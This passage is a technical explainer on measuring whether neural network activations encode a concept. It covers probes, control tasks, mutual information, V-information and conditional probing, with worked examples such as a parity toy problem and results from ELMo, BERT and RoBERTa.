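# Measuring whether a neural network represents a concept: V-information, description length and structure functions

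## Probes, and why their accuracy does not settle what a network encodes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. A language model computes such a list for every word or word fragment in its input. Researchers call these numbers the network's activations, or its representation of the input. Training determines how the network computes them, and a single activation seldom has a meaning that a person could name. Much research on the insides of networks therefore starts from a concept that already has a name, such as "noun" or "this statement is true", and looks for it in the activations.

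Researchers usually test whether a network represents a concept by training a probe, a small model (most often a classifier) that predicts the concept from the network's activations alone. If the probe predicts well, they report that the network "encodes" or "represents" the concept. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this work flourished from 2016 to 2019, when researchers found many linguistic properties in activations. Probes remain among the most widely used tools in the field. But the result depends on the probe as well as the network, and a more powerful probe will generally find more, so it is not obvious that "the network encodes X" means anything independent of the probe used.

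### How a researcher trains a probe

Part of speech is the standard example. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies ELMo, a 2018 language model whose activations for a word depend on the surrounding sentence. The paper uses text from the Penn Treebank, a collection in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, plural noun or adjective. These tags are the concept labels, which are the values of the concept that people or a rule supply for each input.

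The researcher runs ELMo over the sentences and stores the activation vector *h* that its first layer computes for each word. ELMo itself stays frozen from then on. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies *h* by a matrix *A*, adds a vector *b*, and turns the resulting 45 scores into 45 probabilities:

p(tag | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Training adjusts only *A* and *b* to raise the probability of the correct tag over 39,832 training sentences. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences outside the training set. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 97.2% of the tags right. A stronger probe, with a layer of 1,000 nonlinear units between the activations and the output, got 97.3%.

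### Measuring fit in bits

Accuracy counts a probe's correct guesses but ignores how confident the probe was. Information-theoretic measures account for confidence, and they also express a probe's fit and its complexity in the same units, so the two can be compared.

The entropy of a label is the average number of bits that it takes to send one label, using the best code available to someone who knows only how common each label is:

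H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Suppose half of all words are nouns, a quarter are verbs, an eighth are adjectives and an eighth are adverbs. A good code gives nouns the codeword 0, verbs 10, adjectives 110 and adverbs 111. The average length is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits, which equals the entropy. A code that ignores the frequencies uses log₂ 4 = 2 bits for every label.

Cross-entropy is the average number of bits per label when the sender builds the code from a model's probabilities, which may be wrong. A label to which the model gave probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits. A model that gave all four tags equal probability would produce the 2-bit code above, and the extra quarter of a bit comes from the error in its probabilities.

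A probe uses the activations to assign probabilities to each word's possible tags. Suppose it gives the correct tags of four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Encoding those tags then takes 0.15, 0.32, 0.74 and 3.32 bits, or 4.53 bits in total. Without the activations, encoding the same tags would take 7 bits on average. Three of the four guesses are right, but the confident mistake accounts for most of the total, which accuracy would not show.

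Cross-entropy is also what a probe's training normally minimizes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) points out that training a probe therefore amounts to searching for a short code for the labels. A code that gives each of the 45 Penn Treebank tags the same length uses log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits per word, which is about 5.2 million bits for the 950,028 words of the training set. Any useful probe gives a far shorter code. But measuring that code by cross-entropy assumes that the receiver already has the probe, so it leaves out the bits needed to describe the probe.

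### The capacity problem

The capacity of a family of probes is, roughly, how many different labelings its members can fit. Too much capacity is a problem because activations usually retain much of the information in the input. Hewitt and Liang note that if they retain all of it, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A probe's success at predicting part of speech would then show only that part of speech can be computed from the sentence, which was already known.

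The obvious remedy is a weak probe, but a weak probe can miss information that the network encodes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, is a sharper example. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares two published ways of labeling the board. A linear probe reaches an accuracy of 0.74 when the labels are "black", "white" and "empty", which is lower than the 0.80 Garg obtained without a network, by using a record of who placed each disc and ignoring later flips. With labels relative to the player to move ("mine", "theirs" and "empty"), a linear probe reaches 0.99.

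The two labelings describe the same board. A decoder must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is to convert one labeling into the other, which a linear probe cannot do. So a researcher who had tried only the first labeling would have wrongly concluded that the network had no good model of the board.

### Control tasks

To address the problem of too much capacity, Hewitt and Liang measured how well the same probe does on a control task, which has no linguistic content. For part of speech, they assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary (each word type) one of the 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often so that the overall frequencies match the real ones. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so if "run" draws "adjective", every occurrence of "run" is labeled an adjective. No rule connects one word's tag to another's, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word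 from its activations and memorizing its tag.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are the results for part of speech on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
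| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes have nearly identical accuracy on real tags but differ greatly in their ability to memorize. On a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version of the task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did help, and it barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

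Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer and is a strong clue to part of speech. The probe reached 96.3% accuracy even on an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, with a selectivity of 20.6.

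*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Its method, which uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on a control task for part of speech, although by other tests it was the probe least able to learn a task by itself. If control accuracy were due to the probe alone, it should not depend on the activations, but in Hewitt and Liang's own results the same linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily the word can be identified from the activations. Selectivity also depends on both the activations and the probe. For ELMo's first layer it is 26.0 or 4.5 depending on the probe, and the method gives no reason to treat either number as the degree to which ELMo encodes part of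 speech.

### Probing practice in 2026

Recommended practice is still similar. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report control tasks, use the least expressive probe that is adequate, repeat experiments across random seeds and data splits, and test separately whether the network depends on what the probe found. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) build their controls exactly as Hewitt and Liang did, and use selectivity to measure how decodable 12 concepts become while a language model trains.

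Other researchers adapt the control to the shortcut that concerns them most. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label.

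A weaker control, also common, is to shuffle the labels example by example. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way label score between 0.69 and 0.91 across 13 models, and 0.332 on average after shuffling, which is chance. This drop is little evidence of the probes' capacity, because a label shuffled this way has no connection with any new example, and a probe of any capacity will fall to chance on fresh data. A probe can get Hewitt and Liang's random tags right by memorizing them, because each word keeps its tag in new sentences.

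Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, also shuffle labels, but they reduce the number of parameters in the probe as well. Their linear probe for "ambition" in the middle of Llama-3-8B, an open language model, has 4,096 parameters and an accuracy of 91%. With 80 parameters its accuracy is 80%, and with 20 it is 74%. This is better evidence that the accuracy does not come entirely from what the probe itself learns. They concede that there is a continuum between a probe learning a concept and activations encoding it. For short passages, an average of the model's input word vectors, before any layer has processed them, already gives 87% accuracy.

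That last figure suggests another weakness, which is that the words alone may reveal the answer. Garg proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score achievable from a declared set of simple inputs without the network. For published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, the floor is 0.92 to 0.98 and the probes score 0.94 to 0.98. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark, likewise requires a comparison with the strongest classifier based on surface differences. Voita and Titov instead measure the probe's complexity along with its errors.

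### Four claims behind one word

Probe accuracy is hard to interpret partly because "the model encodes X" can mean at least four things, and accuracy is much stronger evidence about some of them than about others.

Saying that a network encodes X can mean that its activations determine X, so that someone with unlimited skill could work out X from them. A looser definition requires only that the activations carry some information about X. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, treats this as the most permissive sense. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Activations can meet the looser definition even if X can't be recovered from them. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, imagine activations that contain only the square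 of a number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The activations reveal the number's size but not its sign, so the best guess at the number, by squared error, is still zero.

The claim that a network encodes X can mean that X is easy to read from its activations. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much more processing. "Easy" needs a standard, and Su and Zhang define decodability relative to a family of decoders and a tolerance for error. A probe tests this claim most directly, but a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent.

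The claim that a network encodes X can mean that the network uses X, so that changing X inside the network would change what it does. Su and Zhang distinguish this from readability with an example involving two numbers. One is X, the other is unrelated to X, and the output depends only on the second. A probe reads X perfectly, but changing X has no effect on the output. Only an experiment that intervenes on the network can show that it uses X.

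Finally, it can mean that the model holds X as its own view. This matters when X is the truth of a statement, since a model can track what a statement says, how plausible it sounds or what some character would think of it without believing it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Truth probes may not detect belief even when they generalize well. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead.

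### A shared example: the parity of hidden bits

Definitions are hard to test on real activations, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem in which everything is known, and we use a version of it here.

Each input is a string of 20 random bits, every bit being 0 or 1 with equal chance. A hidden subset *S* of the 20 positions, with two or more members, fixes the concept label:

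y = (sum of the bits in S) mod 2

The label, called the parity of those bits, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the subset is positions 3, 7 and 12, and the bits there are 1, 0 and 1, the label is 0. There are 1,000 labeled cases. Both labels are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit per label, and sending all 1,000 labels without any help costs 1,000 bits. Three representations stand in for the activations of three networks:

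- **Representation A** is the 20 raw bits. They determine the label exactly, but no single bit gives any hint of it, which is why the subset needs at least two members. Someone who knows that the label is a parity can treat each case as a linear equation and recover the subset by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving such systems, once 20 of the cases are linearly independent. Among 1,000 random cases that is all but certain.
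- **Representation B** is a single bit, equal to the label except that an independent random error flips it 10% of the time. No decoder can get more than 90% right on average.
- **Representation C** is the 20 raw bits plus one more coordinate, which always equals the label.

A determines the label and B does not. Even so, we would naturally say that C encodes the parity, be unsure about B, and say that A does not encode it.

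## Mutual information and the decoder without limits

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, avoid the question of which probe to use by defining encoding without one. They argue that probing should estimate the mutual information between the concept label and the activations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much an unlimited decoder can reduce uncertainty about the label by using the activations. It depends only on how often each label occurs with each activation vector, so the choice of probe cannot change it.

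Let Y be the concept label and R the activations. The conditional entropy H(Y | R) is the average number of bits that it takes to send a label when sender and receiver both have the activations and know the true probability p(y | r) of every label given those activations. Mutual information is the difference that the activations make:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

It is 0 if the activations give no hint of the label, and H(Y) if they determine it.

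### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real network, but a probe supplies approximate ones, q(y | r). Since −log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), averaging over all cases splits the probe's cross-entropy into two parts:

H_q(Y | R) = H(Y | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average number of extra bits per label that the code costs because q differs from p (a quarter of a bit in the earlier example of four word classes). It is never negative, because no code beats, on average, the one based on the true probabilities. The probe's cross-entropy is therefore at least H(Y | R), which gives a lower bound on mutual information:

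I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R)

For example, Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT, a language model whose activations for each word depend on the whole sentence. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probe's cross-entropy was 0.23 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag, up to sampling error.

Every probe gives a valid bound, and a better probe gives a tighter one. So the right probe is the one that predicts best, whatever its size. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks of varying depth and width and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe reveals linguistic structure in the activations or has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues reply that there is no difference. They also see no reason to penalize memorization.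 If a probe identifies each word from its activations and remembers the word's usual tag, it is using information that the activations contain.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers remain divided over this advice. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) estimates conditional entropy from cross-entropy in the same way, and compares probes ranging from linear models to deep networks. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) raises the capacity problem as an objection to probes that can approximate any function.

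### The parity example

Mutual information is easy to compute for the three representations of the parity example. In A, the 20 raw bits determine the label, so H(Y | R) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. C also determines the label, so it too scores 1 bit. B is a single bit that is wrong 10% of the time, like the faulty disk drive that MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses to introduce noisy channels. The uncertainty that remains is

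H(Y | R) = 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

A therefore ties with C, even though the label must be computed from A but is stored directly in C. B comes last, even though a good guess is easy to read from it. A linear probe gains nothing from A, so it would give a lower bound of 0 bits on the mutual information. That bound is valid but very loose, and a decoder that used Gaussian elimination would raise it to the true value.

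### Activations carry what the input carries

The tie between A and C is an instance of a general result. Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, a network's activations carry exactly as much information about any label as the input does. The proof has three steps, with S standing for the input sentence:

1. The network computes R from S and nothing else. Anyone who has S can therefore compute R and do whatever a decoder of R would do, so I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; R). This is the data-processing inequality: processing can lose information about the label but cannot add any.
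2. Assume that different inputs always produce different activations, a property called injectivity. Then a function exists that recovers S from R. It may be hopelessly hard to compute, but an unlimited decoder can use it. The data-processing inequality now applies in the other direction, so I(Y; R) ≥ I(Y; S).
3. Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so they are equal.

They argue for the assumption by pointing out that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors, so even if the vectors were drawn at random from a bell curve, the probability that any two coincide would be zero. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because a network does not draw its activations at random. The argument also doesn't account for the limited precision of numbers in a computer.

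Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different final activation vectors in language models that process text from left to right, as GPT-2 does. They treat the distance between the two vectors as a function of the network's parameters. This function is smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the distance is not zero. The vectors therefore differ with probability one at random initialization, and they still do after any finite number of steps of gradient descent. The team also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, making about 5 billion comparisons per model, and found no two that were the same.

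Limited precision matters only when it is severe. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a few at 4 bits.

The proof does not cover BERT, whose activations for a word also depend on later words. In a left-to-right model, a word's activations depend only on the text up to that word. The activations for "love" in "love is blind" can't reflect "is blind", which shows that "love" is a noun, so they carry the information in the text up to that word and not in the whole sentence.

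Mutual information therefore can't measure most of what researchers want to know. An untrained network's activations carry as much information about every label as a trained network's, because injectivity already holds at initialization. Different layers also carry the same information as each other, if the activations at all positions are taken together. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words, which would then carry as much information as the activations.

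Pimentel and colleagues accept that if encoding means mutual information, looking for syntax in activations is pointless, because we know the answer before any experiment. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, make the same point about mathematics problems. A problem with a unique answer already determines that answer, so what matters is whether a model can compute it.

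Probing could still measure how easily a decoder can extract the label. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm uses the activations at every position to recover a prompt one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, trying candidates until the activations match. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. The final vector alone also identifies the prompt, so mutual information is the same in both cases, but they leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from that vector to future work.

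Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but do not offer one. They reject the number of layers in the probe as a measure, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded range if it has enough units.

### Control functions and gain

They do offer a baseline. Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the activations and replaces the labels. A control function does the opposite: it keeps the labels and replaces the activations R with something computed from them, c(R), that contains less. Their control functions map each activation vector to the word it came from, and then to a fixed vector for that word, which removes the influence of the sentence. The gain is the information lost on the way:

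gain = I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R)) = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R)

The data-processing inequality implies that the gain cannot be negative. They estimated the gain by training one probe on R and another on c(R), then subtracting the R probe's cross-entropy from the c(R) probe's.

The experiments covered 11 languages and two tasks: part of speech, and the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. The main control was fastText, a set of ready-made word vectors. These are some of the results, in bits:

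| Language and task | Label entropy | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, part of speech | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Korean, part of speech | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Turkish, part of speech | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| English, dependency label | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Turkish, dependency label | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

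BERT carried more information about part of speech than fastText in only five of the 11 languages, and the gain never exceeded 9% of the label's entropy. It carried more information about dependency labels in all 11, but the largest gain, in English, was 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is a poor test of what a model represents about context, because the word alone nearly determines it.

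The negative gains must be estimation errors, because an amount of information cannot be negative. With limited training data, the probe on BERT's activations falls further short of the ideal than the probe on fastText. The estimates therefore depend partly on how easy the information is to extract, which the definition was meant to exclude. Perfect probes would remove the error, but the gain would then equal the information that the sentence adds about a word's tag once the word is known. That quantity is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, and does not depend on BERT.

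Errors can also create a gain without new information. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. Let *x* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label be 1 more often when *x* is not 0. A linear probe learns nothing from *x* alone. Adding *x*² lowers its cross-entropy by about 0.04 bits, although *x*² is a function of *x*.

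Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding signals from inside real image classifiers to the classifiers' confidence improves predictions of their mistakes. They generated the labels from confidence alone, so the true gain was zero, but a neural-network probe still showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests. The software had kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy. When they instead kept the version with the lowest cross-entropy, all the false gains disappeared. But the corrected comparison missed a small real signal in all 40 trials.

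More practically, the data-processing inequality sets a ceiling on probe scores, which Garg pairs with the floor described earlier. In one experiment, a network learned to combine the results of simulated studies, and a probe predicted the studies' total precision from the network's activations. The share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 on data like the training data to 0.40 on data unlike it. The most that any decoder could explain from the input itself also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling on the familiar data and 82% on the unfamiliar data, so its lower score does not show that the representation was worse.

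### Two reasons for a low cross-entropy

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's original question with the same mathematics. Putting the definition of mutual information into the formula for cross-entropy gives

H_q(Y | R) = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The label's entropy is fixed, so the cross-entropy can be low because the activations carry much information about the label, or because the probe's predictions are close to the true probabilities. They argue that these are Hewitt and Liang's two explanations, rich activations or a probe that has learned the task.

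They also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. If researchers measure selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, both methods subtract one cross-entropy from another, and each has an error equal to the difference between two KL divergences, up to a constant. With ideal randomization, the two errors differ only by terms that do not depend on the representation.

Ideal randomization requires the control labels to be independent of the activations, and the output of the control function to be independent of the real labels. Neither condition holds in the experiments that started the debate. Hewitt and Liang give each word a fixed random tag, so the activations help to predict the tags. The fastText vectors, which are the output of the control function, reduce the uncertainty about the real English tags from 3.61 bits to 0.39.

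The experimental support is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with over 10,000 settings in English, French and Spanish, and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this high agreement because, within either method, rankings based on accuracy and on cross-entropy correlate just as weakly (0.06 to 0.18). A more natural reading is that all these rankings are largely unrelated.

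Their decomposition is more useful when combined with the injectivity theorem. If two networks both give every input its own activation vector, H(Y) and I(Y; R) are the same for both. Any difference in probe performance between them, beyond sampling error, must then come from the KL divergence. Pimentel and colleagues treat this divergence as an error to minimize, but it is the only term that can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, or C from A. Its size depends on which decoders are allowed.

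## V-information: what a limited decoder can extract

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) modifies mutual information by replacing the unlimited decoder with a fixed set of decoders, V, which represents an observer with limited abilities. V-information is the number of bits per label that the best decoder in V gains from the activations.

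### The definition

A decoder *f* takes an activation vector *r* and gives each label *y* a probability, f[r](y). It must also give probabilities when it receives no activations, which Xu and colleagues represent by a null input, ∅.

A set of decoders V counts as a predictive family if it meets a condition called optional ignorance. If a decoder in V can output some distribution P, V must also contain a decoder that outputs P for every input. The observer can then always ignore the activations and make a fixed guess. Linear probes meet the condition because a probe whose matrix *A* is zero outputs softmax(b) for every input.

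The V-entropy is the observer's uncertainty without the activations:

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

In words, it is the lowest average number of bits per label that decoders in V can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, when they see no activations. The conditional V-entropy is the same quantity when they do see them:

H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[R](Y)]

V-information is the difference, or how many bits per label the activations save this observer:

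I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

A researcher estimates V-information by training one probe on the activations and another on a blank input, then subtracting the first probe's cross-entropy on held-out data from the second's.

V-information equals mutual information when V contains all functions. One of those functions gives the true probabilities p(y | r), so the best decoder's KL divergence from them is zero.

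The other special case applies when the label is a number. Suppose every decoder in V predicts a bell curve with variance ½, centered on a linear function of the activations, φ(r). With natural logarithms, the cost of a label is then (y − φ(r))² plus a constant, so the best decoder is the one with the smallest squared error. Without activations, the best center is the label's mean, and the average squared error is the label's variance. Subtracting gives

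I_V(R → Y) = Var(Y) − (mean squared error) = Var(Y) · R²

where R² is the share of variance that linear regression explains. A researcher who reports R² for a linear probe is therefore already reporting V-information, up to a scale factor.

### Linear V-information in the parity example

Let V be the set of linear probes. Representation A, the 20 raw bits, has zero V-information. To show this, let the label be s = +1 or −1 and the probe's score be z = w·r + b. Encoding a label then takes log₂(1 + e^(−sz)) bits.

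1. The subset has at least two members, so each single bit is independent of the label. Hence E[s·rᵢ] = 0 for every bit, E[s] = 0, and therefore E[sz] = 0.
2. The cost is a convex function of sz, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average of sz, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. The labels cost 1 bit without any activations, so the probe gains nothing.

B is a single bit, and a linear probe can output any probability for each of its two values, including the correct 0.9 and 0.1. Its V-information is therefore the full 0.53 bits. For C, increasing the probe's weight on the coordinate that equals the label brings the cross-entropy as close to zero as we like. No single probe reaches zero, which is why the definition uses an infimum rather than a minimum.

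| Representation | Mutual information (bits) | Linear V-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A: raw bits | 1 | 0 |
| B: noisy copy of the label | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| C: raw bits plus the label | 1 | 1 |

Linear V-information puts the three in the order that we would naturally choose, with C first and A last.

### How computation creates usable information

Like mutual information, V-information is zero when the activations are independent of the label, and it is never negative. It can't be negative because of optional ignorance, which means that an observer who receives the activations can always ignore them and make the best guess available without them.

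It differs in how it responds to computation. Xu and colleagues imagine intercepting an opponent's messages, encrypted with the RSA system. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the opponent's plans as the original text does. But if V is a class of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted text X is useless to them, while the decrypted text t(X) is not:

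I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Decrypting a message can create V-information, even though processing data cannot increase mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. This is possible because a limited observer may be able to decode the decrypted message t(X) but not compute it from the encrypted message X.

A neural network's layers can make information easier to extract, as decryption does. If a network received the raw bits of A and computed their parity in a later layer, that layer could look like C. The mutual information would stay at 1 bit, but linear V-information would rise from 0 to 1 bit. V-information can therefore distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, or one layer from another, where mutual information can't.

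Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated videos of moving digits. In one version the digits moved deterministically, so mutual information was the same for every pair of frames and did not indicate their order. V-information, with an image-prediction network as V, still revealed the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

Unlike mutual information, V-information is asymmetric. For example, cryptography relies on functions *h* that are believed to be easy to compute but hard to invert. If *h* is hard to invert and V contains only efficient decoders, X has far more V-information about *h*(X) than *h*(X) has about X.

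### Larger families

Adding decoders to V can lower the two V-entropies but never raise them, since the old decoders remain available. V-information is the difference between the two entropies, so it can rise or fall.

Suppose 90% of labels are 1, and the activation is a single bit that equals the label. Let V be a small family whose decoders can only predict a label with certainty or assign 50/50 odds. Without the activation, the best decoder assigns 50/50 odds, for a loss of 1 bit per label, because a certain prediction has infinite loss when it is wrong. With the activation, the loss is zero, so the V-information is 1 bit. If V instead contains all functions, the loss without the activation falls to 0.47 bits and the loss with it is still zero, so the V-information is 0.47 bits, which equals the mutual information. The small family's V-information is higher only because its decoders predict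 the labels less well without the activation.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, give the condition that prevents this. If both families can match the overall frequencies of the labels, the larger family extracts at least as much information. Any probe with a freely trained vector *b* can match them. H_V(Y) then equals the ordinary entropy, and the cross-entropy formula from the previous section gives

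I_V(R → Y) = I(Y; R) − (smallest KL divergence that any decoder in V achieves)

For ordinary probes, V-information is mutual information minus a penalty for what V cannot compute. If a weak family scores high, stronger families can extract the label too, but they may also be able to extract it when the weak family scores low.

### Estimating V-information from data

Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors. V-information is easier, provided that V is not too rich. Xu and colleagues prove that if the logarithm of every probability that decoders in V assign lies between −L and L, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the V-information computed from N independent cases differs from the true value by at most

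4 · Rad_N(V) + 2L · √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

The first term contains the Rademacher complexity, a formal measure of capacity based on how well the best member of the family can match N random plus and minus signs, on average. For linear probes with bounded weights, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For the set of all functions, it doesn't shrink if every case has its own activation vector, because some function fits any pattern of signs, and the bound then gives no useful guarantee.

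Requiring probabilities to stay above a fixed minimum excludes the ever-larger weights with which a linear probe approaches 1 bit on C. The bound can also be loose. If the minimum is 1/32 (so that L is 5 bits) and we want 90% confidence, the second term alone is 0.77 bits for the 1,000 cases of the parity example. It is 0.025 bits for the 950,028 words of the Penn Treebank training set, if we treat the words as independent.

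The theorem also assumes that we have found the best decoder in V for the sample, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network. Overfitting adds further error. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models to predict whether one sentence implies another. After ten passes through the data, the estimated V-information was at its lowest for all four, although accuracy had barely declined. The models had begun to assign lower probabilities to the right answers before they started to choose wrong ones.

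### Conditional probing

Researchers often compare a layer with a simple baseline, such as the network's input vectors for single words, by subtracting the baseline probe's score from the layer probe's score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing* how this can mislead. A representation might contain only the aspects of part of speech that the word itself does not determine. Few words are ambiguous, so this representation would score worse than the word alone, and the difference would be negative even though the representation contained exactly the information about context that the researcher was looking for.

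Their alternative is to give the baseline Z to both probes. One sees Z with a vector of zeros in place of the activations, and the other sees Z and the activations together:

I_V(R → Y | Z) = H_V(Y | Z) − H_V(Y | Z, R)

This is the number of bits that the activations save an observer who already has the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from the activations' score instead gives H_V(Y | Z) − H_V(Y | R), which penalizes the activations for any baseline information they have lost or made harder to read. Pimentel and colleagues' gain has this second form. With an unlimited decoder, the two formulas would agree in their case because they compute the baseline from the activations.

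Optional ignorance must now hold separately for the baseline and the activations. A probe with a random, frozen first layer doesn't meet this condition, because that layer mixes the two inputs and later layers can't ignore just one of them.

Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to ELMo and to RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, with the word vectors at the bottom of each network as the baseline. These are the gains for part of speech in RoBERTa, calculated from the V-entropies that they report:

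| RoBERTa layer | Scores subtracted (bits) | Conditional probing (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 11 | 0.182 | 0.224 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

A fifth of the gain disappears between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtraction, but almost none does when measured by conditional probing. The information that becomes harder to extract in the later layers is mostly information the word vectors already contained. ELMo's second layer similarly trails its first by 0.04 bits with subtraction but by only 0.02 with conditional probing, which largely supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity was distorting the comparison. Conditioning also narrowed the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it did not change the trends for named entities or sentiment.

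Conditional gains, like raw probe scores, should be compared with the highest value the decoder could achieve. In Garg's experiment with simulated studies, a linear probe's conditional gain, measured in R², fell from 0.58 on familiar data to 0.31 on unfamiliar data, but the largest gain possible for a linear decoder fell by a similar amount, from 0.62 to 0.33.

Garg also applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, using the record of who placed each disc as the baseline. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 for the labels "black", "white" and "empty", and raised it by 0.180 for "mine", "theirs" and "empty".

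### Scoring single examples

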